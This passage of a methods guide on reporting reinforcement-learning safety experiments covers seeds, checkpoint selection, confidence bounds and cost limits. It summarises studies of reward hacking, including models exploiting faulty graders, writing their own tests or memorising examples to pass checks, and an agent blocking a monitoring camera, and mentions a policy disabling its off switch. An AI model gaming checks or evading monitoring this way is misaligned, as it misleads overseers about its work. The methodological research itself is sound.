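| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3 | 85.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 51.6 |

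AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop for Open-RS3 is about five problems. Tu and colleagues estimate that the seed and sampling settings alone can move scores on this test by 3 to 5 points, which could explain several of the smaller changes. They also found that prompt templates and dataset versions shift scores by several points, and that model descriptions often omit the exact version.

These figures show that published scores depend heavily on test conditions, but the list has no scores for the starting models, so it can't show how much of each trained model's gain would remain under equal conditions. For evidence on that, Tu and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which starting models narrowed or closed the gap when given as many attempts as the trained models. They propose plotting accuracy against the number of attempts, k, for both models, to show whether the trained model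 is ahead at every k or only at one convenient value.

A fair comparison must also account for questions a model declines to answer. On one set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a model of the same family and size trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same (17.4% and 17.1%). The main difference was that the model trained by reinforcement learning gave answers, many of them wrong, instead of declining, which could matter more for safety than a change in accuracy would.

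### Which policy was tested, and which runs are missing

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Most experiments save many, and authors who test them all and report only the safest result will overstate safety. Suppose a robot's ten checkpoints each collide in 5% of episodes, and the authors test each on 50 episodes. Any one checkpoint has about an 8% chance of showing no collisions, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 55% if the tests are independent. The paper could then truthfully report a policy with no collisions in 50 episodes, though that policy is no safer than the others.

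The remedy is to fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint before looking at the results, apply it on one set of episodes, and measure the chosen checkpoint's safety on another. The simplest rule is to use the final checkpoint of every run. Stopping training early can be reasonable, but the paper must state what triggers the stop and whether a user would have access to the same signal. For example, stopping when the true reward falls works only in a synthetic experiment.

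The same problem arises when authors choose between settings. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checking program. In one condition, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, which was the same for every problem. Three learning rates produced rewards within 0.001 of each other. At a learning rate of 0.001, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong rose by an average of 0.028, which is within measurement error. At 0.003, it rose by an average of 0.600 and increased in all ten runs.

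The two learning rates could not be separated by reward alone. Li and colleagues broke ties by taking the smallest learning rate, and they reported this rule along with the results for the other rates. Without that information, a reader would see either a nearly harmless loophole or a disastrous one, depending on which rate was chosen. The model has about 100,000 parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to large models, but the selection problem doesn't depend on model size.

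A paper should be equally open about discarded runs. A run may crash because of numerical instability, or the researchers may stop it because it is going badly. In both cases, the remaining runs are a biased sample. Tetteh and Fleming account for 4,222 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) of recorded training, of which 3,949 went to completed runs, 265 to full runs that were interrupted or restarted, and 8 to pilots. They also identify a run that saved only its untrained starting policy and exclude it from the test results. A paper can report this information in a few lines by listing each missing run with its seed, the step at which it stopped, and the reason.

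### Comparisons, graders and rollouts

If the reward is learned, the record should include the source, number and timing of the comparisons. The invented warehouse paper reports only that there were 2,000 comparisons. If they all came from the first tenth of training, the clips mostly show a robot moving at random, and nobody judged the tight corners that a skilled robot cuts. If they all came from the end, the reward may be poorly defined for the clumsy behaviour of a new agent. The paper should give the number of comparisons collected at each stage, the length of the clips and the method for choosing pairs. If people compared the clips, it should also give the number of labellers and their instructions. If a program did, it should give the true reward behind the program's answers and any deliberately added errors.

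A paper on a language model trained with RLVR should describe the grader in similar detail, not just report its error rate. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to their faulty grader that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. The difference depended on whether the remaining errors were ones that the model already tended to make across many problems.

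Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show in *SimHack* how much the rest of the training recipe matters. They did 325 training runs under 33 recipes, using about 9,000 GPU-hours. They trained versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the full set of tests or a weaker check, which was the deliberate loophole. In one version of the task, the model could write its own test function, and the weaker check ran that function instead of a real test. In the other, the weaker check ran only the examples printed in the problem, so the model could memorise their answers.

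Deng and colleagues measured the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole. They varied model size, learning rate, problem order, and the number of rollouts, which are the answers the model generates for each problem at each step. With the same starting model, changing the learning rate, problem order, or number of rollouts shifted the onset. Starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders did, and raising the number of rollouts above 16 could also make the onset earlier. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner.

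Each step covered 16 problems by default, so 16 rollouts per problem produced 256 answers per step and 64 rollouts produced 1,024. An onset that comes after fewer steps may therefore not come after fewer answers, which is another reason to record both the number of steps and the number of answers generated.

Deng and colleagues then fitted a simulator to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others, and those predictions were off by 23.5%. The onset therefore varies a lot even between runs of the same recipe, so a single run of each of two recipes is weak evidence of which is safer.

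Both errors were exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because hacking never took over in its runs. Runs that never reached the onset were counted as reaching it at the last step. Over the other seven recipes, the errors averaged 12.9% and 26.9%.

The order of the problems had the largest practical effect. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings, then trained real models on them. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than under four ordinary orderings of the same problems. A paper that reports "no hacking after 200 steps" without the order omits a factor that can nearly double the time before hacking takes over.

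The configuration files for the runs in their paper named an 8-bit version of the optimiser, the procedure that updates the network. That version was incompatible with the rest of the software, which silently substituted the standard one. The record should describe what ran, and the only way to be sure of that is to log it from inside the program.

Many recipes also include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually called a KL penalty. Its strength β belongs in the record. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of answer y to question x would be proportional to

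π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model and r is the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one grow by a factor of e², about 7.4. With β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. But two answers with the same reward keep their original odds. If one is correct and the other exploits a loophole, the penalty at any strength leaves their ratio where it started.

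Real training updates weights shared by all questions for a limited number of steps, often with a very weak penalty or none. Li and colleagues used no penalty in their main experiments, and the ratio rose or fell depending on the learning rate and how many problems shared the loophole. A penalty is therefore no guarantee against reward hacking, and a paper that relies on one should measure its effect.

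### Repeating a run and reproducing a finding

Exact repetition means running the same code with the same seed and getting an identical policy. Reproduction means getting the same finding from new runs, ideally done by other people with their own code. Exact repetition helps find bugs and check that a paper's results came from its published code. It does not show that the finding is true, because a program that miscounts costs will make the same mistake on every run.

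*GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) made training runs exactly repeatable in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. Learning programs usually exchange messages with Gazebo through separate software, and the simulated physics may advance by a varying number of steps before an action arrives. GzDRL runs everything in one process and advances the physics only after the action has arrived. On a drone-hovering task, five runs with the same seed produced identical networks at every checkpoint and a final return of 18.43 each time. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

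Because the five runs were identical, they provide no more evidence about the method than one run would. They also used the same hardware, and the guarantee covers numerical readings of the drone's state but not camera images. Still, Haridevan and colleagues show that exact repetition is possible for at least some tasks, so authors who use this kind of simulator can be expected to attempt it.

Runs with the same configuration and seed can still produce different results. Tetteh and Fleming's two identically configured sets of drivers had different catastrophe rates even on the seeds they shared. One likely reason is that the driving simulator can draw new traffic at every reset, whatever the scenario seed, and they kept this feature during training for variety. Another possible reason is that the runs shared a cluster with several models of graphics processor. Reporting "we fixed the seed"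 for these experiments would have been true but misleading.

They made the tests repeatable by keeping the traffic fixed and creating a new simulator for each episode, because a reused one carried over information from earlier episodes. When they repeated five episodes, the returns, costs and lengths were identical. But the test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios, and nobody logged which scenarios each run included, so the overlap is unknown.

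Authors who cannot make training repeatable can still publish:

- the trained policies, so that others can repeat the tests even if they cannot repeat the training;
- the code, the library versions and the settings as logged during the run;
- the return and cost of every run, including the bad ones, and not just the averages;
- the scenarios or questions that each run met in training and in testing;
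- for a learned reward, the fitted network and the comparisons behind it;
- for a language model, the sampled answers with the grader's verdict on each;
- every source of randomness that the seed does not control;
- the difference between at least two runs with the same seed and settings.

The last item requires one extra run and gives readers a first idea of how much noise remains after the authors have fixed everything they can.

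## Choose the number of training runs and state the uncertainty

Two runs with the same seed give a first idea of the noise. Measuring it takes several runs with different seeds, and many papers have too few. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, a policy-gradient method, ten times with identical settings except the seed. The task was to make a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah move forwards. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. There was no real difference between the groups, but their learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large when no real difference exists.

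Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a split with a striking difference between the groups is easier to find than its p-value suggests. Still, published comparisons often used no more than five runs per group. Henderson and colleagues criticise papers that averaged fewer than five runs, or that reported only the best few from a larger set.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, labelled "Algo1" and "Algo2", and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), even though both sets used the same code for DDPG, another well-known algorithm. At the usual 5% threshold, a false alarm like this should happen once in 20 comparisons. To check the real rate, they repeatedly drew two separate groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs in each group, Welch's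 t-test gave false alarms slightly more than 5% of the time. A test based on bootstrap intervals, explained below, gave them about 10% of the time.

### What a few runs can tell

Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly uncertainty falls as runs are added. For CRAX, they trained eight algorithms from 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, 1,280 runs in total, and computed the 95% confidence interval for smaller numbers of seeds. The interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two runs, 40% with three, and 22% with five. These figures are averages over the algorithms and over both reward and cost.

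The averages combine tasks with very different interval widths. With ten runs, the interval was about 5% of the mean on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. With 20 runs, it was still near 30% on the hardest tasks, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar results, so their interval was narrower than the interval from all 20. Those three runs alone would not have revealed that the uncertainty was understated.

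The usual interval for an average is

mean ± t · s / √n,

where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier that allows for the fact that s is itself an estimate. The last column below assumes a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Runs | t (95%) | Half-width in standard deviations | Half-width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | 44.9 |
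| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.47 | 2.3 |

A paper has to state what the number after "±" represents. For five runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, an author could correctly print ±5 (the standard deviation), ±2.2 (the standard error, s/√n) or ±6.2 (the 95% confidence interval).

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that two methods get n runs each, and that scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ under both. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is Δ, the observed gap will be larger than Δ minus 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the authors therefore need

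Δ − 0.84 σ√(2/n) ≥ 1.96 σ√(2/n),

which rearranges to

n ≥ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / Δ².

| True gap (points) | Runs per method if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 44 |
| 2 | 99 |
| 1 | 393 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when runs are few, because it leaves out the t multiplier. Including it raises 4 runs to 6 and 16 to 17.

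Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training language models on a small budget, gives the same figures of 16, 44 and 99. Verma uses the same formula, so this agreement checks only the arithmetic. The standard deviation of about 5 points is more useful evidence because it comes from Verma's own experiments. In one caption, Verma calls a 5-point gain defensible with three runs, but the table it describes gives 16, as does the formula. According to the formula, the smallest gap that three runs per method can reliably detect is over 11 points.

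*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a separate project, uses a similar standard deviation of about 4.4 points. For a 90% chance of detection, it calculates that each method needs 17 runs if the gap is 5 points and 102 if it is 2 points. When the project fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters, the variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change tested in the data or the recipe. But the model's written reasoning was entirely in Greek, the intended language, under all three seeds. The same runs can be noisy on one measure and steady on another, so authors should estimate σ for the safety measure itself rather than reuse the value for accuracy or reward.

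Colas and colleagues recommend estimating σ in a pilot study. In their example, two variants of DDPG had standard deviations of 1,341 and 990 over five runs each, and their averages differed by 1,382. If that was the true gap, an experiment had a 51% chance of missing it with five runs per variant and a 19% chance with ten. The p-value fell from 0.1 with five runs each to 0.0037 with ten. For a safety paper, it would be better to set Δ at the smallest gap that would matter to a user, because a promising gap in a small pilot is often exaggerated.

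Small pilots also tend to underestimate σ. Colas and colleagues show that an estimate from five pilot runs can easily be 40% too low, in which case the calculation could give 7 runs when 17 are necessary. They advise doing at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the formula gives. For many teams, 20 pilot runs would take more compute than the experiment they had planned, but they can at least state how many runs they used to estimate σ.

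Reducing σ is sometimes cheaper than adding runs. Verma found that one setup, which stored the model's weights in a 4-bit format, had about a third of the usual standard deviation, and this cut the requirement from 56 runs to about 7. More test episodes can help too, up to a point. The variance of a measured collision rate has two parts:

σ² = (variance between policies) + (variance from testing) / (episodes per policy).

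If policies collide in about 10% of episodes, with a true standard deviation of 4 percentage points between policies, testing each on 50 episodes gives a total σ of about 5.8 points. Testing each on 1,000 episodes lowers σ to about 4.1 points and halves the number of training runs needed. More episodes than that barely reduce σ, because nearly all the remaining variation comes from training.

Authors should fix the number of runs before they see results. Adding seeds until a difference becomes significant produces false positives far more than 5% of the time. Testing many things at once also makes false positives more likely. Eight independent comparisons at the 5% level have about a 34% chance of producing at least one, and the simplest correction is to divide 0.05 by the number of comparisons.

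### Averages that leave out the dangerous runs

A single failed run can lower the mean score a lot, so many reinforcement-learning papers report the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less affected by extreme scores than the mean and uses more of the data than the median. It is a sensible choice for comparing the typical reward of several methods over many tasks.

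The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval around a statistic computed from n training runs. A program draws n runs at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and computes the statistic on that sample. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The method does not require the distribution to have a particular shape, but there must be enough runs to represent it. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

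Suppose that a method produces 20 policies, of which 18 collide in 1% of episodes and two collide in 50%.

| Statistic | Collision rate | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.9% | 1.0% to 13.3% |
| Interquartile mean | 1.0% | 1.0% to 1.0% |
| Worst run | 50% | – |

The interquartile mean discards the worst five policies, including both dangerous ones. Its interval has no width because a resample changes the mean only if it contains six or more copies of the dangerous policies, which happens about 1% of the time. So a paper could report a collision rate of 1.0% with no apparent uncertainty, even though one in ten users would get a robot that crashes in half its episodes.

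For a safety measure, the paper should report the mean, the worst run, and the number of runs above a stated limit. It can also include the interquartile mean. The bootstrap should resample whole runs. If it resamples episodes pooled across runs, the interval covers only the policies already trained and does not cover a policy from a new run.

Neither statistic helps if the dangerous policies are missing from the sample. If five training runs have no collisions, no resample will have any either, so the bootstrap interval will be 0 to 0.

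### When no run has failed

Zero failures need a different calculation. Suppose that a share q of a method's training runs end in an unsafe policy. The probability that n independent runs all turn out safe is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all five training runs are safe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability that a run is unsafe is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. If the probability were higher than that bound, five safe runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. When all n runs are safe and n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

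| Safe runs, with no unsafe run | Upper bound on the share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 45% figure is the highest share of unsafe runs that five runs cannot rule out by themselves, not an estimate of the true share. An author who thinks the true share is much lower needs another argument for it. Establishing an upper bound of 5% takes 59 runs if none is unsafe, or 93 if exactly one is.

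The invented warehouse paper has five policies and 1,000 episodes without a collision. Putting 1,000 into the same formula gives a bound of 0.3% per episode, which sounds far more reassuring than 45% but applies more narrowly. If the episodes are independent, 0.3% is a valid bound on the average collision rate of these five policies under the test conditions. Each policy had only 200 episodes, so the bound for any one of them is 1.5%. For predicting how a sixth policy from a new seed would behave, the 1,000 episodes count as five observations.

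Suppose one in ten runs of this method produces a robot that collides in 20% of its episodes, and the other runs produce robots that never collide. The average collision rate is then 2%. If 1,000 episodes each came from a freshly trained robot, the chance of seeing no collision would be about 2 in a billion. But the paper reports on only five trained robots, and the chance that none of the five ever collides is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Testing the same five robots for a million episodes wouldn't change that chance.

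There is some direct evidence that one policy is a poor guide to another. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight agents on each of two small control tasks. On fresh states, policies from different seeds chose the same action 51.4% of the time, which Liu could not distinguish from chance. This is only a reason for caution, because the tasks are simple and policies that choose different actions may still be equally safe.

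Both calculations assume independent samples. If the simulator and the policy have no randomness, 200 episodes from the same starting position are one episode repeated 200 times. Training runs that share one learned reward are not independent evidence about rewards, which need a separate experimental design to study. The 45% bound also assumes that testing would detect any unsafe policy. If "unsafe" means colliding in more than 1.5% of episodes, 200 episodes will detect a policy at that limit 95% of the time, and the bound rises to about 47%.

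A shortage of runs also weakens comparisons between methods. Suppose a baseline produces three unsafe policies out of five and a new method produces none. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.17. The p-value would fall just below 0.05 if the baseline produced four unsafe policies instead of three.

### Show every run

Sometimes no summary describes the runs adequately. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics with a reward that required the final answer in a box. They then asked the trained models to write the answer after four hash marks instead. Before this training, the model had followed the same request in 95.45% of its responses.

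| Seed | Rate after training (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 60.12 | −35.33 |
| 84 | 25.62 | −69.83 |
| 85 | 97.95 | +2.50 |
| 86 | 59.51 | −35.94 |
| 87 | 21.08 | −74.37 |

The score measures whether the response used the requested format, whether or not the answer was right, so the drops are failures to follow an instruction, not losses of mathematical skill. The average change is −42.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −81 to −4. Without the best and worst runs, the average is −47. A reader could not learn from either average that two runs lost about 35 points, two lost more than 69, and one improved slightly.

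A team that did only one run would have had a one-in-five chance of drawing seed 85 and reporting that training does no harm. A large test set would not have prevented this error. Each model answered 1,319 questions, which gives a sampling error of about ±2.6 points at a rate of 60%, but the five runs span 77 points. Chang and colleagues state that their bootstrap intervals, which resample questions, do not cover the variation between training seeds.

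The odd run also held up when the prompt changed. Chang and colleagues reworded the request in two ways and tested all five models on 300 of the questions. Under every wording, seed 85 improved and the same four models got worse. The researchers had chosen seeds 86 and 87 before extending the experiment, and they excluded no run because of its result. Without those two facts, a reader might suspect them of selecting seeds to make the effect look large.

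The standard deviation of the five changes is about 31 points, six times the figure in the worked example above. With that much noise, detecting a 5-point difference between two methods would take about 600 runs of each.

A full report also shows how much scores vary within each run. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games, with ten seeds for each combination, and had each trained policy play its game 100 times. A2C's mean score on Q\*bert was about 2,425, but scores near the mean were among the rarest because individual policies had one cluster of low scores and another of high scores. On Space Invaders, the two clusters appeared when the researchers pooled the scores of all ten policies.

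These experiments measured game scores, but if they had measured harm, the two patterns would require different responses. If every policy usually behaves well but sometimes behaves badly, switching policies will not help, and the user needs a safeguard during operation. If some policies consistently behave well and others consistently behave badly, the user can test each one before deployment and reject the bad ones.

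With five or ten runs, a plot can show one point per run, and a table can list each run's seed, number of test episodes and number of violations. With 100 runs, a histogram can replace the plot and a downloadable file can replace the table. Testing a finished policy on more episodes takes far less computation than training a new one, so researchers can rarely justify omitting the spread within runs.

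### When the authors can afford only one run

Training a very large model 16 times, let alone 59, is often infeasible. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), a study of pretraining, notes that repeating runs with independent seeds is uncommon at its scale, and cites comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method. The cost of training explains why the evidence is missing, but it doesn't make one run more informative, so the claim has to change to fit the evidence available.

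| Claim | Can one run support it? |
|---|---|
| This policy caused the harm in 3 of 1,000 test episodes | Yes, for this policy under these conditions |
| This method can produce an unsafe policy | Yes, if this run did and the authors have ruled out a bug |
| This method always produces safe policies | No, although one unsafe run can refute it |
| This method rarely produces unsafe policies | No, since one safe run rules out only shares above 95% |
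| This method is safer than that one | No, unless other evidence shows that the noise is far smaller than the gap |

A single run is therefore much more informative when the policy behaves unsafely. One policy that disables its off switch is enough to show that the training setup can produce this behavior, but if the policy leaves the switch alone, the result is mostly a reason to train more policies.

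Verma argues that one seed can suffice when variation within the trial is small. In a measurement of EAGLE-3, a technique for speeding up text generation, results varied little between prompts and differed by only 1.6 points across sampling temperatures, so Verma puts the error at about ±2 points. This reasoning works for measuring a fixed system but not for measuring the effects of training. In the study by Chang and colleagues, each model could be measured to within a few points, yet the next seed still gave a very different result. Verma also rules out single-seed claims about training gains or stability, having once claimed on one seed that training with 4-bit weights matched the quality of the 16-bit version and later retracted the claim.

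Teams with a limited budget can do better than running everything once. They can repeat only the reinforcement-learning stage, starting each time from the same pretrained model. Chang and colleagues did this five times with a 7-billion-parameter model, at 100 training steps per run. The resulting claim applies only to that starting model, but this is usually the model the team cares about. Teams can also drop some planned comparisons and use those runs to repeat the one that supports the safety claim.

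Researchers can also measure the noise on a smaller model. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), also about pretraining, calls repeated training at every scale prohibitive and instead reports results for four designs retrained from three seeds at a small scale. Three runs were enough to make every comparison significant at p < 0.005 because the gaps were large relative to the noise. This approach is riskier for reinforcement learning because a small model may be unable to find a loophole that a large one exploits. The small model's consistent results would then not show how much the large model's behaviour varies.

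The number of runs belongs beside each result, whatever the budget, because it often differs within one paper. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* lists the seed counts for its experiments in an appendix. Most of the main experiments used three seeds, some used one, and one configuration has two because training diverged on the third.

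## Report safety results separately from reward

Reward alone can't show which agent is safer, however many training runs a paper reports. Tomilin and colleagues plot two example episodes of Point Goal, a CRAX task in which a small robot earns reward by reaching goals in an arena full of hazards. PPO, which ignores cost, reached 33 goals by driving straight through hazards. CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever cost is over the limit, drove around most hazards and reached 31 goals, so the two agents' rewards would look nearly the same.

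A safety claim needs six results besides reward:

- how often the agent completes its task;
- the cost of the final policy;
- the violations during training;
- the largest single violation;
- the result of the worst training run;
- the safety limit that the authors used.

### The limit applies to each policy

In symbols, the usual constrained problem is to find the policy that maximises

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

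where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, d is the limit, and E is the average over episodes of that one policy.

Discounting can also change whether a robot meets a safety limit. Suppose a robot scrapes a shelf at each of the 100 steps from 300 to 399, at a cost of 1 per step. The plain sum is 100, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the discounted sum is only about 3.1. If the limit is 25, the robot exceeds it on the plain sum but not on the discounted sum. Tomilin and colleagues define their constraint with discounting but report the plain sum over an episode, which is easier to interpret. A paper should say which sum its limit applies to.

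Since E averages over the episodes of one policy, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still have some terrible episodes. Averaging over training runs hides more, because the constraint applies to each policy separately. Here are invented results for five warehouse robots, with a limit of 25 per episode:

| Seed | Deliveries completed | Mean cost | Largest cost in one episode |
|---|---|---|---|
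| 1 | 94% | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | 91% | 8 | 60 |
| 3 | 96% | 6 | 22 |
| 4 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 95% | 91 | 240 |
| Average | 76% | 22 | – |

The average cost of 22 is within the limit only because the fourth robot hardly moves. Without that robot, the average would be 27.5, which is over the limit. The fifth robot's cost is more than three times the limit.

A cost limit that is too easy to meet can also make a result look better than it is. On two CRAX tasks at the easiest difficulty, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, PPO finished within the cost limit of 25 although it has no safety mechanism. Staying under 25 on those tasks therefore doesn't show that a constrained method's safety mechanism works. Authors can check for this problem by reporting the cost of an unconstrained agent trained in the same way.

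Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. Authors should therefore fix the limit before seeing results, explain what it means in terms of harm, and ideally also report results under a stricter limit.

Combining safety and reward in one ranking loses information. Across eight tasks at three difficulty levels, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the safety limit in 96% of cases but had the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O had the highest reward in eight cases but stayed within the limit in only 71%. Which method is better depends on how bad a violation would be, and readers can decide that if the report gives safety and reward separately.

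### Violations during training

A final policy can stay within the limit even if the robot violated it for a long period during training. Those violations hurt nobody if the robot trains only in a simulator, but they matter if it trains in a real warehouse or keeps learning after deployment.

For each method, Tomilin and colleagues compute the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit:

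(1/d) × average over training of max(C(t) − d, 0),

where C(t) is the cost per episode of the policy at point t. If the limit is 25 and cost is 75 for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards, the overshoot is (50/25) × 0.2, or 0.4.

They report this measure for four constrained methods. On Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated person must move forward without exceeding a speed limit, all four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's average overshoot on this task was larger than the limit itself. P3O also had the best average score for learning speed, so a paper that reported only learning speed and final cost would have made it look like the obvious choice.

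The fourth method, FOCOPS, never exceeded the limit on this task, but this is weak evidence that it learns safely because it barely learned the task.

Violations can occur even when overshoot is zero. A robot that incurs a cost of 24 in each of 5,000 training episodes accumulates 120,000 units of cost without exceeding a per-episode limit of 25. The measure also uses evaluation episodes run at intervals during training, which may not reflect what happened while the agent was exploring. A claim about safety during training needs a count of violations in the training episodes themselves.

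### The largest violation and the worst run

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports more about safety than most papers do. Its method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy that can steer the robot back to a region where a simple controller is proven safe. It then trains a second policy to do the task. At every step, a safety layer replaces the second policy's proposed action with the nearest one that still lets the backup policy return the robot to that region.

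In the harder of the two main tasks, a simulated drone tries to follow a vertical loop while staying under a 3-metre ceiling. The top of the loop is at 3.5 metres, so a drone that follows the path perfectly will break the limit. An episode counts as safe only if the drone stays under the ceiling at every step. For each of ten seeds, the experimenters chose a checkpoint using ten episodes and then tested it on 1,000. The table gives results for six of the eight methods.

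| Method | Safe episodes | Safe episodes, worst seed | Largest violation (m) | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 47.3% | 0% | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| SAC, high penalty | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.004 | 1.14 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 0% | 1.79 | 1.94 |
| CPO | 70.0% | 0% | 2.41 | 10.62 |
| MPS | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.99 |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.60 |

For CPO, a well-known method for the constrained problem, the paper reports that 70% of episodes were safe on average, with a standard deviation of 45.8 percentage points. This fits seven policies that were safe in every episode and three that were safe in none, so no policy was near 70% safe. The paper also reports an interquartile mean over seeds of 83.3%, which is even further from what a user with one of the three unsafe policies would experience.

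CPO's position error suggests that in some of its "safe" episodes, the drone may simply have been falling. CPO's drones were typically more than 10 metres off the path, although the loop has a radius of only 1.5 metres. The task sets no minimum altitude, and a drone in free fall would drop about 22 metres during the 2.1-second episode.

The share of unsafe episodes also doesn't measure how bad they were. In the paper's other main task, a vehicle has to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. CPO was safe in 64.2% of episodes, but at its worst it left the lane by about 77 metres. When the experimenters switched off the safety layer of one trained PS2-RL drone, it crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, but its largest violation per episode averaged only half a metre. CPO looks much better than this drone if only the share of safe episodes is compared.

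Fuller reporting also lets readers catch mistakes. For a baseline called CBF-RL, the main drone table lists 99.8% safe episodes and a largest violation of 0.21 metres. An appendix table lists the lowest safety rate of any seed as 100%. The paper states that both tables use the same 10,000 episodes, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

PS2-RL achieved its perfect score under restricted conditions. The method assumes that the designers know how the drone moves, and the test episodes began only from positions where the backup policy could recover. Ten safe runs alone would leave a wide confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs. Much of the support for the safety claim comes from the mathematical proof, and the tests mainly check that the software behaves as the proof assumes.

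### Finding no unsafe behaviour

A robot can avoid hitting anything by never moving, so SafeLife, a set of puzzles introduced in Weights & Biases' *Measuring Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, measures damage to the surroundings separately from success at the task. The article warns that an agent told to minimise its influence on the environment might do nothing at all.

The same problem affects experiments on reward hacking. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method meant to prevent hacks that take several steps. An ordinary agent will take a step that earns nothing now if it leads to more reward later. Under MONA, the agent maximises only

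E[A₀ + γA₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹Aₕ₋₁],

where A₀, A₁ and so on are an overseer's approval of each action and h is a small number of steps. The overseer looks further ahead than the agent and can approve of actions that will be useful later. With h = 1, the agent cares only about approval of its next action, so it has no reason to set up a hack that pays off ten moves later.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, by Nathan Heath, examines one of MONA's original tests. A camera monitors an agent doing a delivery task on a 4 by 4 grid. The agent can push a box in front of the camera, which disables the monitoring penalty and lets the agent score twice. Heath used data released with the original work for ordinary RL and for MONA with exact approval, and ran new experiments with learned approval.

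| Training | Hacked | Did the intended task | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows are convincing together. Ordinary RL is a positive control, since it shows that an agent can find the hack and that the test can detect it. The 99.9% result shows that MONA with exact approval produced a capable agent that did the job without hacking. These rows confirm the original analysis without repeating the training, so they are not independent evidence.

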